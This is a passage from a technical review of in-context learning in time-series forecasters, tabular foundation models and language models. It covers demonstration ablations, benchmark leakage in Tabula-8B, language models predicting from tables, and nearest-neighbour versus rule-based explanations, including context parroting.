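A network can ignore its demonstrations if the query alone reveals the answer. Suppose the code 1 always stood for rising series in pretraining and 9 for falling ones. The network could memorise these meanings, and would then fail on a dataset where the codes mean something else. Saha and Shmakov therefore reassign the codes at random for every training input. With three classes the codes are 1, 5 and 9, and only the demonstrations show which code belongs to which class. The software reads the answer by averaging the output series and picking the nearest code.

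For forecasting, all the series in a training input get the same change, such as an added trend, an added seasonal pattern or a stretched time axis, and the next input gets a different one. What counts as an anomaly also varies, so a sudden shift in level may be unusual in one input and normal in another.

The last measure is to pair the same query with different demonstrations. A week of bakery sales might appear once with forecasting examples, once with anomaly detection examples and once with classification examples. The correct outputs would be next week's sales, a series of zeros and ones, and a constant. A network that ignored the demonstrations would give the same output each time, so it could be right at most once.

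The researchers introduced these tasks in stages. In the first stage, all the training inputs were forecasting queries, 60% without examples and the rest with them. They added classification, anomalies and gaps in the third stage, and the queries with several correct answers in the last. Training on all the tasks without these stages reduced the skill score for probabilistic forecasts on fev-bench from 46.8% to 30.2% and made the results on the other tasks much worse.

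### Forecasting with and without examples

iAmTime's MASE corresponds to a skill score of 35.4% on fev-bench, about the same as for Chronos-2, and 32.0% on GIFT-Eval, which is slightly higher. TimesFM-3 scores higher on both.

GIFT-Eval may not be a fair test of iAmTime on unseen data. Saha and Shmakov say they excluded datasets that overlap with either benchmark, but their list of training data includes several that are also in GIFT-Eval, such as M4 and KDD Cup 2018. The list also includes a collection of Australian temperature and rainfall series, on which iAmTime's probabilistic error was 0.375, while the other pretrained models scored between 0.538 and 0.569. KDD Cup 2022 is in both the training list and fev-bench.

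Comparing the same trained model with and without examples is more informative. The table shows its skill scores for probabilistic forecasts and its win rates against other models on fev-bench, with four examples and with none.

| Type of task | Skill with examples | Skill without | Win rate with | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single series | 37.8% | 37.1% | 81.5% | 75.9% |
| Several series | 58.2% | 58.2% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
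| With covariates | 48.4% | 48.4% | 73.3% | 73.5% |

For single series, examples reduced the error by only about 1%, although the higher win rate suggests that many tasks improved slightly. With covariates, examples made almost no difference. A promotion column already pairs past sales with promotions, so further examples may add little. Overlap with the training data could also hide some of the benefit, since a model gains less from examples of a dataset it has already seen.

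The researchers also trained a version on the same range of tasks without demonstrations or the special tokens. It forecast slightly better than the full model, with a skill score of 47.5% on fev-bench versus 46.8%. A user who only needs forecasts therefore has little reason to prefer a model trained on demonstrations. This result may not carry over to TimesFM-ICF, which uses up to 50 examples and started from a weaker base model with a much shorter history.

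### Missing, shuffled and wrong demonstrations

Saha and Shmakov also changed the demonstrations while keeping the trained model and queries the same. In the table, the forecasting column gives skill scores for single series on fev-bench, the gaps column gives mean squared error (lower is better), and the anomalies column gives F1 scores.

| Demonstrations | Forecasting | Classification accuracy | Error in filling gaps | Anomalies |
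|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.8% | 81.3% | 0.073 | 93.6 |
| Correct, in another order | 37.8% | 81.2% | 0.073 | 93.5 |
| Outputs swapped between inputs | 30.9% | 11.0% | 0.215 | 71.3 |
| Outputs hidden | 36.8% | 21.1% | 0.170 | 78.5 |
| Taken from another task | 20.4% | 18.4% | 0.239 | 67.8 |
| None | 37.1% | 20.6% | 0.173 | 78.1 |

Without demonstrations, the model forecasts almost as well as it does with them, but it can no longer classify. Hiding only their outputs has nearly the same effect as removing the demonstrations, so the input series alone contribute little. The order of the demonstrations doesn't matter, as expected, because the design gives them no position.

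The results with swapped outputs are the clearest evidence that the model uses the pairing of inputs and outputs. With swapped outputs, classification accuracy fell to 11%, below the 20.6% without any demonstrations, because the model followed the wrong labels. Swapping would have done little harm if the model used the demonstrations only to recognise the kind of task.

Wrong examples are also a practical risk in forecasting. Examples from another task lowered the skill score by 17 points, whereas correct ones raised it by less than one. On the single-series part of GIFT-Eval, correct examples did not help. The relative error was 0.354 with them and 0.351 without. A user who is unsure whether the examples suit the query would do better to leave them out of an ordinary forecast.

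In another experiment, the quality of the examples mattered more than whether they came from the same domain as the query. The researchers trained a version of the forecaster without climate and health data, then tested it on those domains. With examples from the same domains, it won 71.3% of comparisons and had a skill score of 50.1%. With examples from the training domains, the figures were 69.0% and 50.8%. Distorting the same-domain examples lowered the win rate to 66.2% and the skill score to 46.7%.

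To find where the network stores what it has learned from the demonstrations, Saha and Shmakov ran it on generated problems with corrupted demonstrations. Partway through, they replaced the query's start and middle tokens with those from a run with correct demonstrations. This removed 82% of the error that the corruption had added in classification, 80% in anomaly detection and 78% when filling blocks of missing values, but only 28% in forecasting. Tokens from an unrelated run removed 4% to 7%. The two tokens therefore carry most of the information that defines the task, except in forecasting.

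The researchers saw the same pattern in a second network when they added the same components to Chronos-Bolt, an earlier forecaster from Amazon, and trained it in the same way. Four demonstrations raised its classification accuracy from 21.8% to 69.4% and its forecasting skill score on fev-bench from 41.7% to 43.2%. The same researchers trained both networks with the same method, so these tests don't show how TimesFM-ICF would respond to swapped or irrelevant examples.

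### Classifying series without training a classifier

Suppose the chain records the temperature of its ovens during every batch, and wants to recognise faulty batches from the curve. The usual method is to convert each curve into a vector with a pretrained network, then train a small classifier on the labelled vectors. Fang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification*, object to calling this zero-shot, because someone still has to fit the classifier. They also found that results depended heavily on the choice of classifier, which makes it hard to compare the pretrained networks. With ten or fewer labelled series, the classifier may overfit.

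Their model, TIC-FM, replaces the trained classifier with in-context learning. An encoder converts each series into a vector, as before. A small network called an adapter then adjusts the vectors for a transformer, which takes all the labelled series and predicts labels for the unlabelled ones in one pass. The transformer works like the tabular models described earlier, with each series in place of a row. The developers even pretrained it on data from random structural causal models.

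Like those models, TIC-FM averages predictions made with different class numberings and breaks up problems that have too many classes.

Fang and colleagues report that TIC-FM outperformed existing time-series foundation models across the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection for classification, with consistent gains when labels were very scarce. But they trained the adapter on the training portions of those same datasets, so only the test series were new, and a user with a different dataset might see a smaller benefit. They also describe a version whose adapter was trained only on generated data, which is a better test of performance on new datasets.

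Saha and Shmakov compared several in-context classifiers with trained ones on ten datasets in which each example consists of several series, such as the movements of a hand along three axes.

| Method | Training on each dataset | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UniTS | whole network | 75.0% |
| iAmTime with a linear classifier | classifier only | 73.3% |
| RocketPFN | none | 72.9% |
| ROCKET | classifier only | 72.5% |
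| iAmTime with demonstrations | none | 71.0% |
| TimEE | none | 70.1% |
| XGBoost | whole model | 66.0% |
| TiCT | none | 60.7% |

ROCKET computes a large number of fixed random features from each series and fits a linear classifier to them. On average, the best in-context method, RocketPFN, scored slightly higher than ROCKET and iAmTime slightly lower, but the gaps on some individual datasets were large. On a handwriting dataset, ROCKET reached 58.8%, iAmTime 31.2% and RocketPFN 15.8%. On a dataset of alcohol measurements, RocketPFN reached 68.8% and the other two about 45%.

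The figure for iAmTime needs some caution. Saha and Shmakov say it used four demonstrations, but one of the ten datasets contains recordings of ten spoken digits. Four demonstrations can show the codes of at most four digits, so the model could not have reached the reported 92.1% accuracy on that dataset without further information. Its pretraining also included 200,000 labelled series from the archives that supply the test datasets, so it may have already encountered some of these classification problems.

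### Series with missing values

Sensors fail and shops forget to report their sales, so real series often have gaps. Most forecasters accept missing values in the history, but a user may also want to fill them in. Saha and Shmakov tested how well iAmTime does this on four datasets, hiding blocks of eight steps until about a quarter or half of each series was missing. They gave the model four demonstrations, each pairing a series that had gaps with its complete version. The table gives mean squared errors with half the values hidden. The fourth column shows the lowest error among UniTS, MOMENT, GPT4TS and TimesNet, all trained on these datasets.

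| Dataset | iAmTime with demonstrations | iAmTime without | Best trained model | Straight line across the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature, 15 minutes | 0.081 | 0.213 | 0.081 | 0.265 |
| Transformer temperature, hourly | 0.132 | 0.299 | 0.132 | 0.840 |
| Electricity use | 0.065 | 0.172 | 0.068 | 1.002 |
| Weather | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.026 | 0.066 |

With demonstrations, iAmTime did about as well as the best trained model on two datasets, slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. Without demonstrations, it tended to continue the series instead of repairing it, and on the weather data it did worse than a straight line. It may have led on electricity use because its pretraining included electricity data from the same source.

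Different demonstrations can make the same network detect anomalies in two different ways. In the first, the demonstrations pair series with zeros and ones, and the network marks unusual steps directly. In the second, the demonstrations pair each series with a copy of itself. The network's copy of the query tends to smooth out unusual values, so a large difference between the two indicates an anomaly. The two methods had average F1 scores of 93.6 and 94.4, respectively, over five datasets, compared with 89.2 for UniTS, the best of the other models.

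These F1 scores overstate how precisely the methods locate anomalies. The standard scoring method counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the model marks any step within it. The researchers also set the threshold using the proportion of anomalies in each dataset, which a user would normally have to estimate. Both conditions also applied to the version without demonstrations, which scored only 78.1.

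## Language models given examples as text

A general language model can also predict from labelled examples if the user writes them out as text. Because it was pretrained on text, it can use information that most numerical models ignore, such as the meaning of column names. This helps most when there are few labelled examples or none. With 64 examples, specialised tabular networks have been more accurate, and they need far less computation to run.

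### Writing rows and series as text

A common prompt format writes each row of a table as short sentences. A house might become "The area is 60. The age is 5. The distance is 0.5. What is the outcome?", followed by "sold fast". The prompt repeats this pattern for every labelled house and ends with the unsold house's features and the same question. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token, as it does for any text, and its continuation is the prediction. The prompt can also explain the task and list the allowed answers.

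The software can let the model write an answer and then interpret the text, or it can compare the probabilities of the possible labels. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 32 datasets. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, comparing probabilities lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.04 without examples and by at most about 0.01 with 64 examples. Comparing probabilities was 4.5 times faster without examples and 1.4 times faster with 64. To predict a price, developers often divide the range into quartiles, four classes with a quarter of the data in each, and the model names one.

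Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a text format for time series in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*. In this format, sales of 198, 204 and 251 become "1 9 8, 2 0 4, 2 5 1". The spaces give each digit its own token. Without them, the software might turn a whole number into a single token. Commas separate the days. The model continues the list several times, and the median for each future day is the forecast. At one token per digit and comma, the bakery's 736 days of sales take about 2,900 tokens, compared with 46 patches in Chronos-2.

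### What column names and descriptions add

Grushina and colleagues tested how much column names and task descriptions help on 24 datasets when the model sees no labelled examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had an AUC of 0.625 with neither, 0.682 with real column names, and about 0.73 with both. With 64 labelled examples, the two together added only 0.03, and supplying just one could be worse than supplying neither.

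Across all 32 datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.72 without labels, while a version of TabPFN-3 scored 0.73 to 0.75 with 16 labelled rows. The language model's general knowledge helped almost as much as 16 labels. Both models scored lower on eight datasets published after October 2024, which suggests those datasets were harder and memorisation explains little of the result. However, Grushina and colleagues replaced every AUC below 0.5 with one minus that value. This credits a model for ranking cases backwards, and a user without labels wouldn't know to reverse the ranking.

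The advantage was larger on eight datasets with columns of free text, such as product reviews or job descriptions. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.677 without labels, while CatBoost scored 0.578 with 16 labels. But gradient-boosted trees substantially outperformed language models on *PHBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting which start-ups will raise funding, where the language models received only anonymised numbers, without product names or descriptions.

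A prompt can also contain an expert's decision rules. In tests by Grushina and colleagues, rules alone gave an AUC of 0.57–0.65, depending on the model. Adding a task description raised this to 0.73–0.86, compared with 0.72 for TabPFN-3 with 16 labelled rows. But a language model generated both the datasets and the rules, so the rules fitted the data unusually well, and a real expert's rules would probably help less.

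### Accuracy falls as columns are added

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) studied what happens when a language model has to learn from the numbers themselves. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables as text and asked it to predict all the test labels in one reply, without tools. They compared it with eight conventional classifiers.

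They first looked for datasets that the model had memorised. They removed all rows of one class from the prompt and asked the model to label those rows. Nobody could learn the missing class from that prompt, but the model gave the original labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer. After such checks, they kept 11 of 19 datasets.

They then ruled out several common explanations for poor accuracy:

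- Rounding all numbers to one decimal place made no difference, so long strings of digits were not the problem.
- Asking for fewer labels at a time didn't help either.
- When one of up to 60 columns contained the answer, the model almost always found and copied it, so it could read the format.
- When the researchers moved the classes apart until they no longer overlapped, the conventional methods succeeded. The language model got only about 40% of the way from guessing the most common class to full accuracy.

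Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced each table's original columns with random weighted sums of them and varied the number of sums. The language model was the only method whose accuracy fell as columns were added. With 16 or more, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. The same happened when they spread generated two-column problems over as many as 64 columns, although the extra columns only repeated the same information in different mixtures.

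The model worked well on the original two-column problems. Its predictions matched those of a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the closest labelled point, on 91% of test points. However, the rules it gave to explain its predictions failed to match the data in 14 of 20 problems.

Random sums have no meaningful names, so these tests leave out the main advantage of a language model. They also cover only one model in detail, and Garnelo works for Fundamental, a company that develops tabular models. By contrast, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that large versions of OpenAI's Codex learned to classify points with 16 coordinates from 16 examples per class. Those points followed a simple linear rule, but in Garnelo and Czarnecki's tests Claude also failed on a linear rule as columns were added, so the difference remains unexplained.

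Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, far more than the million that fit into Claude's context. Even if the table fit, reading it once would cost about $80. A language model that can run code could fit boosted trees to the file instead, but the predictions would then come from a fitted model.

### From a few examples to thousands

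By 2024, longer contexts had made "many-shot" prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples possible. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies from that year in which such prompts improved results on difficult datasets.

More examples don't always help, at least in small models. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answered 76% of questions on a science test correctly when given 256 examples and 73% when given 512. It ran out of memory with 1,024. Qwen2.5-7B also peaked at 256 examples on a different task.

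For tables, Qu and colleagues compared newer language models with TabICLv2 on nine small classification datasets. The table shows average accuracy.

| Labelled rows | Qwen3.5-112B | Claude Opus 4.6 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.1% | 53.6% | 51.5% |
| 16 | 53.1% | 54.1% | 58.6% |
| 64 | 57.4% | 60.6% | 65.9% |

Claude was ahead of TabICLv2 with 8 rows but behind it with 16, even though TabICLv2's pretraining included no tables with fewer than 300 labelled rows. Choosing 16 example rows to cover the range of the data raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 52.6% to 55.6%, but choosing 64 rows this way lowered it from 56.9% to 53.0%.

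Grushina and colleagues found an even earlier plateau. The first four examples raised GPT-4o-mini's AUC by 0.038, and going from 8 to 64 added only 0.018. From 4 to 64 examples, TabPFN-3's AUC rose from 0.696 to 0.845. One possible reason is that examples mainly help a language model find relevant knowledge it already has, which is how *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes few-shot prompting. A few examples may be enough for that, whereas estimating an unfamiliar relation between numbers takes many more.

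*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, likewise concludes that language models have only a narrow advantage on tables and that boosted trees overtake them as the number of labelled rows grows. In *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, Çelik and Purucker estimate that language models are useful up to about 64 labelled rows. They work for Prior Labs, which sells a competing product, and they acknowledge that nobody has run an exhaustive comparison. Public test tables may be in the language models' training data, and running large models on hundreds of datasets costs a lot.

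### The same data in the prompt and in fine-tuning

A user with a set of examples can also fine-tune the language model on them. Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using made-up facts that could not have been in its pretraining data. Their data were sentences instead of tables, so the experiments show more about how flexibly a model uses new information than about how well it estimates a numerical relation.

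One dataset described fictional celebrities, and for some of them the name always came before the description. At test time, the model had to name these celebrities from their descriptions. After fine-tuning, it got almost none of them right, because it tended to give names that had appeared as answers during training. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it got nearly all of them right.

Prompting also did better on logical deductions, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "all troff are glon" and "all glon are yomp". The advantage was smaller when the model had to reverse comparisons between nonsense words. Prompting hardly helped when the model was given only one fact about a category and had to infer what followed from it. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because longer contexts interfered with the model's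 answers.

They then combined the methods by prompting a language model to write rephrasings, reversals and deductions from the data, and adding these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than prompting, so the poor results of ordinary fine-tuning came partly from the form of the training data.

*BoostLLM* (2026) reports a small benefit from fine-tuning a language model on tables with very few labels. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on four examples scored an average of 60.0 over nine datasets, compared with 57.9 for XGBoost. Scores on individual datasets varied by several points between runs, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

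Another option is to fine-tune the model on prompts that contain labelled examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this on translation and on turning questions into database queries. If the examples in training were random, the model later gained little from closely related ones. If the examples were always similar to the input, the model tended to copy their labels and did worse on inputs without a close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples in training avoided both problems.

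### Re-examining Tabula-8B

Language models that learn poorly from tables might improve if trained on many of them. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt, 2024) presented Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3-8B fine-tuned on about 4 million tables from the web, written as text. The paper reports that, given a few examples from a new table, Tabula-8B was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN.

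Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, tested how much of this success came from learning to predict from tables. They ran Tabula-8B on 165 of the 329 original test datasets, with four examples per prompt, and compared its predictions with always guessing the most common class.

| Type of task | Datasets | Median gain over the most common class | Datasets with no gain |
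|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 64 | 2.5 points | 30 |
| Several classes | 55 | −0.3 points | 30 |
| Quartiles | 46 | about 33 points | 5 |

Tabula-8B predicted strokes with 94.9% accuracy, the same as guessing "no stroke" for everyone. Nearly all of its typical gain came from quartile tasks, in which the model predicts which quartile a value falls in, and many of the best results on these tasks were for stock prices. In one task, the model had to predict the quartile of Bitcoin's closing price, but the input included the adjusted closing price, which was almost always the same number.

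Gorla and Puduppully also searched the training data for the test datasets with the highest scores and found evidence of leakage for eight of the top ten. The training data contained all 753 rows of a dataset on women's employment, with their labels, under slightly different column names. Another task was to predict the weekday of an exercise session from its date. None of the sessions were in the training data, but 844 unrelated records paired one of the test dates with its weekday, so removing duplicate rows would not have prevented the leakage.

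The final comparison used the same Llama model fine-tuned on 50,000 general instructions, such as requests for health tips. On the 119 datasets without quartiles, the original Llama model had an average accuracy of 47.7%, the instruction-tuned model 58.6%, and Tabula-8B 63.5%. The instruction-tuned model thus reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy without any training on tables.

That percentage makes the two models look closer than they are. Always guessing the most common class gives an accuracy of about 57%, which is already 90% of Tabula-8B's. Tabula-8B scored 6.5 points above that level and the instruction-tuned model only 1.6. The original Llama model is a better baseline. Measured against it, instruction tuning accounts for 69% of Tabula-8B's improvement and training on tables for the other 31%. Removing five datasets with known leakage or an answer evident from the text reduced the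 gap between the two models only from 4.9 to 4.1 points. The remaining gap could come from undetected leakage or from some real learning from tables.

On quartile tasks, Tabula-8B beat always predicting the most common class by an average of 34.0 points, while the instruction-tuned model beat it by only 5.6. Gorla and Puduppully then trained a version of the instruction-tuned model with 10,000 extra examples in the quartile format, taken from 20 other datasets. It gained 25.8 points over the same baseline, closing 71.3% of the gap. On the 14 datasets without stock or other financial data, it did as well as Tabula-8B, gaining 6.7 points to Tabula-8B's 6.5.

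They attribute this improvement to familiarity with the format. But the extra examples were rows from real tables with correct answers, and at least one of the 20 datasets contained stock prices, so the model may also have learned the closing-price shortcut. Either way, 10,000 examples brought most of the benefit that Tabula-8B got from millions of tables.

The results undermine the claim that Tabula-8B learned a general ability to predict from unseen tables, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) fitted simple classifiers to vectors from various language models. Vectors from Llama-3.1-8B generally gave the best results, and those from Tabula-8B also did well, especially with few examples. Gardner and colleagues have apparently not published a reply to the re-examination. According to Gorla and Puduppully,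 the original paper acknowledged that up to a third of the test tables might be in the training data, but argued that this had little effect.

### Forecasts from digits

Language models may have memorised well-known time series too, so Yin and colleagues tested them on series that could not have been in their training data. They generated six kinds of random series and collected stock index data from May to July 2025, after the models they used had been trained. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an older OpenAI model, made the forecasts without fine-tuning or examples from other series.

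The experiment compared plain digit prompts with a version that adds a little random noise to the history before converting it to text. The noise is meant to keep the forecast from depending too much on the exact digits. The table shows mean squared errors, with ranges across the six kinds of generated series.

| Method | Generated series | Dow Jones, hourly | Chinese stock index, every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
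| Language model with added noise | 0.012–0.018 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |
| Language model, plain digits | 0.012–0.019 | 0.0006 | 0.00017 |
| ARIMA | 0.022–0.041 | 0.0016 | 0.00005 |
| Best trained network | 0.946–1.734 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

On the generated series, the language model's errors were about half those of ARIMA, so it can continue patterns in numbers without having memorised them. On the Chinese index, though, the model did worse than ARIMA when given plain digits. The stock results are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a naive forecast, which is often difficult to beat over short periods.

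The trained networks' errors on the generated series were more than 20 times those of ARIMA, which suggests poor training or a difference in how the researchers scaled the data. On one electricity dataset, adding noise reduced GPT-4's error by 29% at one noise level and increased it by 2% at another. On the standard benchmarks, Yin and colleagues reported the best level for each dataset. They did not test any pretrained forecaster, such as Chronos or TimesFM, so their results do not show whether a language model is a good alternative to one.

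## Inferring a rule or copying similar examples

A model can reach the same correct prediction by averaging the outputs of the examples most similar to the query, or by inferring the rule that produced the examples and applying it. In Garnelo and Czarnecki's two-column tests, Claude's predictions looked more like the result of comparing examples. Which method a model uses matters most when the query lies outside the range of the examples.

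### The same examples at x = 5 and x = 20

Suppose the context lists the whole numbers from 0 to 10 with labels that follow y = 2x. For a query of 5, the three nearest inputs are 4, 5 and 6. Their labels average 10, which is correct, and a line fitted to all eleven examples gives the same answer. For a query of 20, the three nearest inputs are 8, 9 and 10, and their labels average 18, while the line gives the correct answer, 40. Choosing different neighbours wouldn't help, because no average of the observed labels can exceed 20.

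The fitted line also computes its prediction as a weighted sum of the labels. For n examples with mean input x̄, the weight of example i is

$$w_i(x)=\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}.$$

At x = 20, the weights run from −0.59 for the input 0 to 0.77 for the input 10. They still sum to one, but the negative weights let the prediction fall outside the range of the observed labels. Ordinary attention weights are never negative, so a single round of averaging labels can't produce such a prediction. A network with several layers can, because it averages learned vectors and then transforms the result.

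TabPFN-3's class decoder ends by averaging labels, but this doesn't show whether the model infers a rule or copies similar examples. The model's earlier layers could already have inferred a boundary between two classes, and the decoder could then give most of the attention to rows on the query's side of that boundary.

Pretraining can affect whether a transformer infers a rule or copies similar examples. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022), transformers trained on synthetic data followed rules when using information stored in their weights, but relied almost entirely on similar examples when using information in the context. Pretraining them on a classification problem with an explicit rule made them follow rules in context too. A pretrained language model also followed rules in context to a surprising degree, and larger models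 did so more.

### Six tabular models compared

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested six tabular models on problems that distinguish interpolating between examples from extrapolating by a rule. Models with similar accuracy sometimes used substantially different strategies. Early layers tended to behave as if comparing examples, and deeper layers more as if applying a rule.

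A good benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will extrapolate. An estate agent who wants to price houses larger than any in the table should hold out the largest known houses and test the model on them. The finding about deeper layers doesn't imply that they recover the true rule, and many real tables may not have a simple one.

### Removing most of the layers

If deeper layers apply rules, removing them should do the most harm where the labels follow a rule. In October 2026, Cannistraci and Vogt replaced a run of consecutive layers in each of eight tabular models with one linear map, fitted on up to 500 rows of each dataset to reproduce the output of the run's last layer. Replacing half the layers this way lowered the median AUC by at most 0.002 in every model. TabPFN-3 stayed within 0.007 of its full version with only one of its 24 final-stage layers left, but the second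 version of TabPFN lost 0.101 on average when reduced to one layer.

The missing layers had contributed to performance, since most of the shortened models fell to chance level without the linear map. The map also had to suit the dataset. In the small TabPFN-type networks described earlier, a map fitted on other generated tasks gave AUCs between 0.43 and 0.83, compared with about 0.9 for networks trained at the reduced depth.

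TabPFN-3 with one layer left still has its column and row stages, so it isn't a one-layer model. But the linear map treats each row separately, so the labelled rows and the query exchange information only once in the last stage. Ordinary classification seems to need little more than this single exchange. The result doesn't show which strategy the model uses, because one layer of attention can average neighbours or perform a step of gradient descent on a linear rule.

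The largest average loss among the six models that represent each row as one vector in their final stage was 0.128, on a dataset called monks-2. A row in monks-2 is positive if exactly two of its six features have their first value. Changing one feature can reverse the label, so it is hard to predict from similar rows. This result fits the idea that depth helps with rules, though it comes from only one dataset. Losses also grew with the size of the dataset and were larger in regression. With one layer, TabPFN-3's R², the share of variance it explains, fell by 0.132, partly because its predictions moved towards the mean.

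*Is One Layer Enough?*, another ICML 2026 paper, also found many redundant layers in six tabular models and suggests that successive layers refine the same prediction. It presents a trial model that applies a single layer repeatedly. Cannistraci and Vogt could not get the same effect by looping the one layer they had kept, but that layer had not been trained for repeated use.

### Nearest neighbours with a learned distance

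In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) write that a "soft" nearest-neighbour method with a learned distance can achieve in-context learning. In a soft method, every labelled row contributes, and more similar rows get more weight. They cite *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning* (Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger, 2025), which trained an in-context model to act as a nearest-neighbour algorithm and found no loss in performance. So this strategy can be enough for good predictions, but ordinary tabular models may still work differently.

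A learned distance can be much better than a fixed one. *T2SPO* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, used TabPFN to estimate how far an agent was from completing a task in a simulated online shop. With 128 labelled examples, TabPFN's error was 13.5% lower than that of the best plain nearest-neighbour method given the same examples and features. With 512 examples it was 35.1% lower, because TabPFN improved with more examples and the plain method did not.

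Shaheen, Ma and colleagues make the most detailed case for this account in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). They pretrained 88 models with the same architecture, each on a single real table with randomly chosen columns as targets, and tested them on two groups of other datasets, 107 in total. A model pretrained only on the pixels of handwritten digits predicted Californian house prices well. Another, pretrained on a table of colleges, performed nearly as well as a random forest on both groups.

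Shaheen and colleagues argue that such narrow pretraining can't provide a prior that covers house prices, as the Bayesian account would require. They conclude that the network learned a general procedure for finding relevant rows and combining their labels. Three further experiments support this:

- They gave each model queries that were exact copies of labelled rows. Models that did well on these copies also did well on new rows, with a correlation of 0.89 across the 88 models.
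- They forced the network to compute queries and keys in the same way. This raised the average AUC by 0.109 on three tables that had been poor for pretraining. It made almost no difference on three good tables or on a large collection of tables.
- They compared attention patterns in 52 models, each pretrained on a different table. The average similarity was 0.50 between two strong models and 0.29 between two weak ones.

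The second experiment makes attention depend on distance. If all the query vectors have length 1, then

$$q_i\cdot q_j=1-\tfrac12\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2,$$

so rows that are closer together get larger shares.

These results fit the nearest-neighbour account but don't exclude rule inference. A model that uses its context badly will fail on both copied and new rows, whatever its strategy. Comparing rows by distance isn't specific to copying. The gradient-descent construction described earlier multiplies inputs in the same symmetric way, but it can predict values beyond the labels in its context, such as 7.47 from examples whose largest label was 6. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out other mechanisms. They tested only networks that represent each row as one token, and pretrained them only on real tables.

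Attention in these models is also far less selective than the word "neighbour" suggests. Cannistraci and Vogt measured its entropy, which is highest when every row gets the same share. The entropy averaged 81% to 95% of the maximum and fell below 70% in only one layer of one model. With 3,000 rows, 90% of the maximum is equivalent to spreading attention equally over about 1,350 of them.

Calling in-context models nearest-neighbour methods wouldn't distinguish them from fitted models. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) shows that decision trees and ensembles of them, including boosted trees, are nearest-neighbour methods with a learned similarity. In a single tree, for example, two houses count as similar if they end up in the same leaf. Trees learn this similarity from the dataset, whereas an in-context model learns how to compare rows mostly in pretraining.

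### Forecasting chaos by copying

Researchers know the true rule behind a simulated dynamical system, unlike the rule behind most real tables, because they wrote the equations that determine how the system's state changes. Many such systems are chaotic, which means small errors grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. An error of one thousandth of the system's range grows to the size of the whole range in about seven Lyapunov times, so even a nearly perfect forecast eventually goes wrong.

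Context parroting forecasts a series by searching its history for the stretch most similar to the latest values and copying what followed, instead of inferring the equations and running them forward. In the series 1, 4, 9, 5, 2, 4.1, 8.9, the last two values, 4.1 and 8.9, resemble the earlier pair 4 and 9, which was followed by 5, 2, 4.1, 8.9. The forecast is therefore those four values, repeated for as long as needed.

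In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) compared parroting with six pretrained forecasters on 135 chaotic systems. Each forecaster received 512 steps of one variable and predicted the next 300, or ten Lyapunov times. Parroting had the lowest error and best reproduced the range of states each system visits. It needed about a millionth of the computation used by the first version of Chronos.

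They then tested four more complex systems. The table shows the mean absolute error over 50 steps for parroting and five of the forecasters, including DynaMix, a small model built for dynamical systems.

| System | Parroting | Chronos | Moirai-2.0 | TimesFM-2.0 | Time-MoE | DynaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.382 | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.505 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.799 | 0.777 |
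| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.206 | 0.425 |
| Simulated coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.004 | 0.624 | 0.070 | 0.076 |

Parroting was best or tied for best on three of the four. The comparison doesn't include Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3, so it shows a weakness of earlier forecasters more than the current state of the field.

Chronos often parrots too, and did best among the transformers on the chaotic systems. With short histories it beat the explicit algorithm, so it must also use other strategies, such as continuing a local trend. Parroting needs a history long enough to contain a close match. Zhang and Gilpin derived how fast its one-step error should fall with the length L of the history:

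$$\text{error}\propto L^{-1/d},$$

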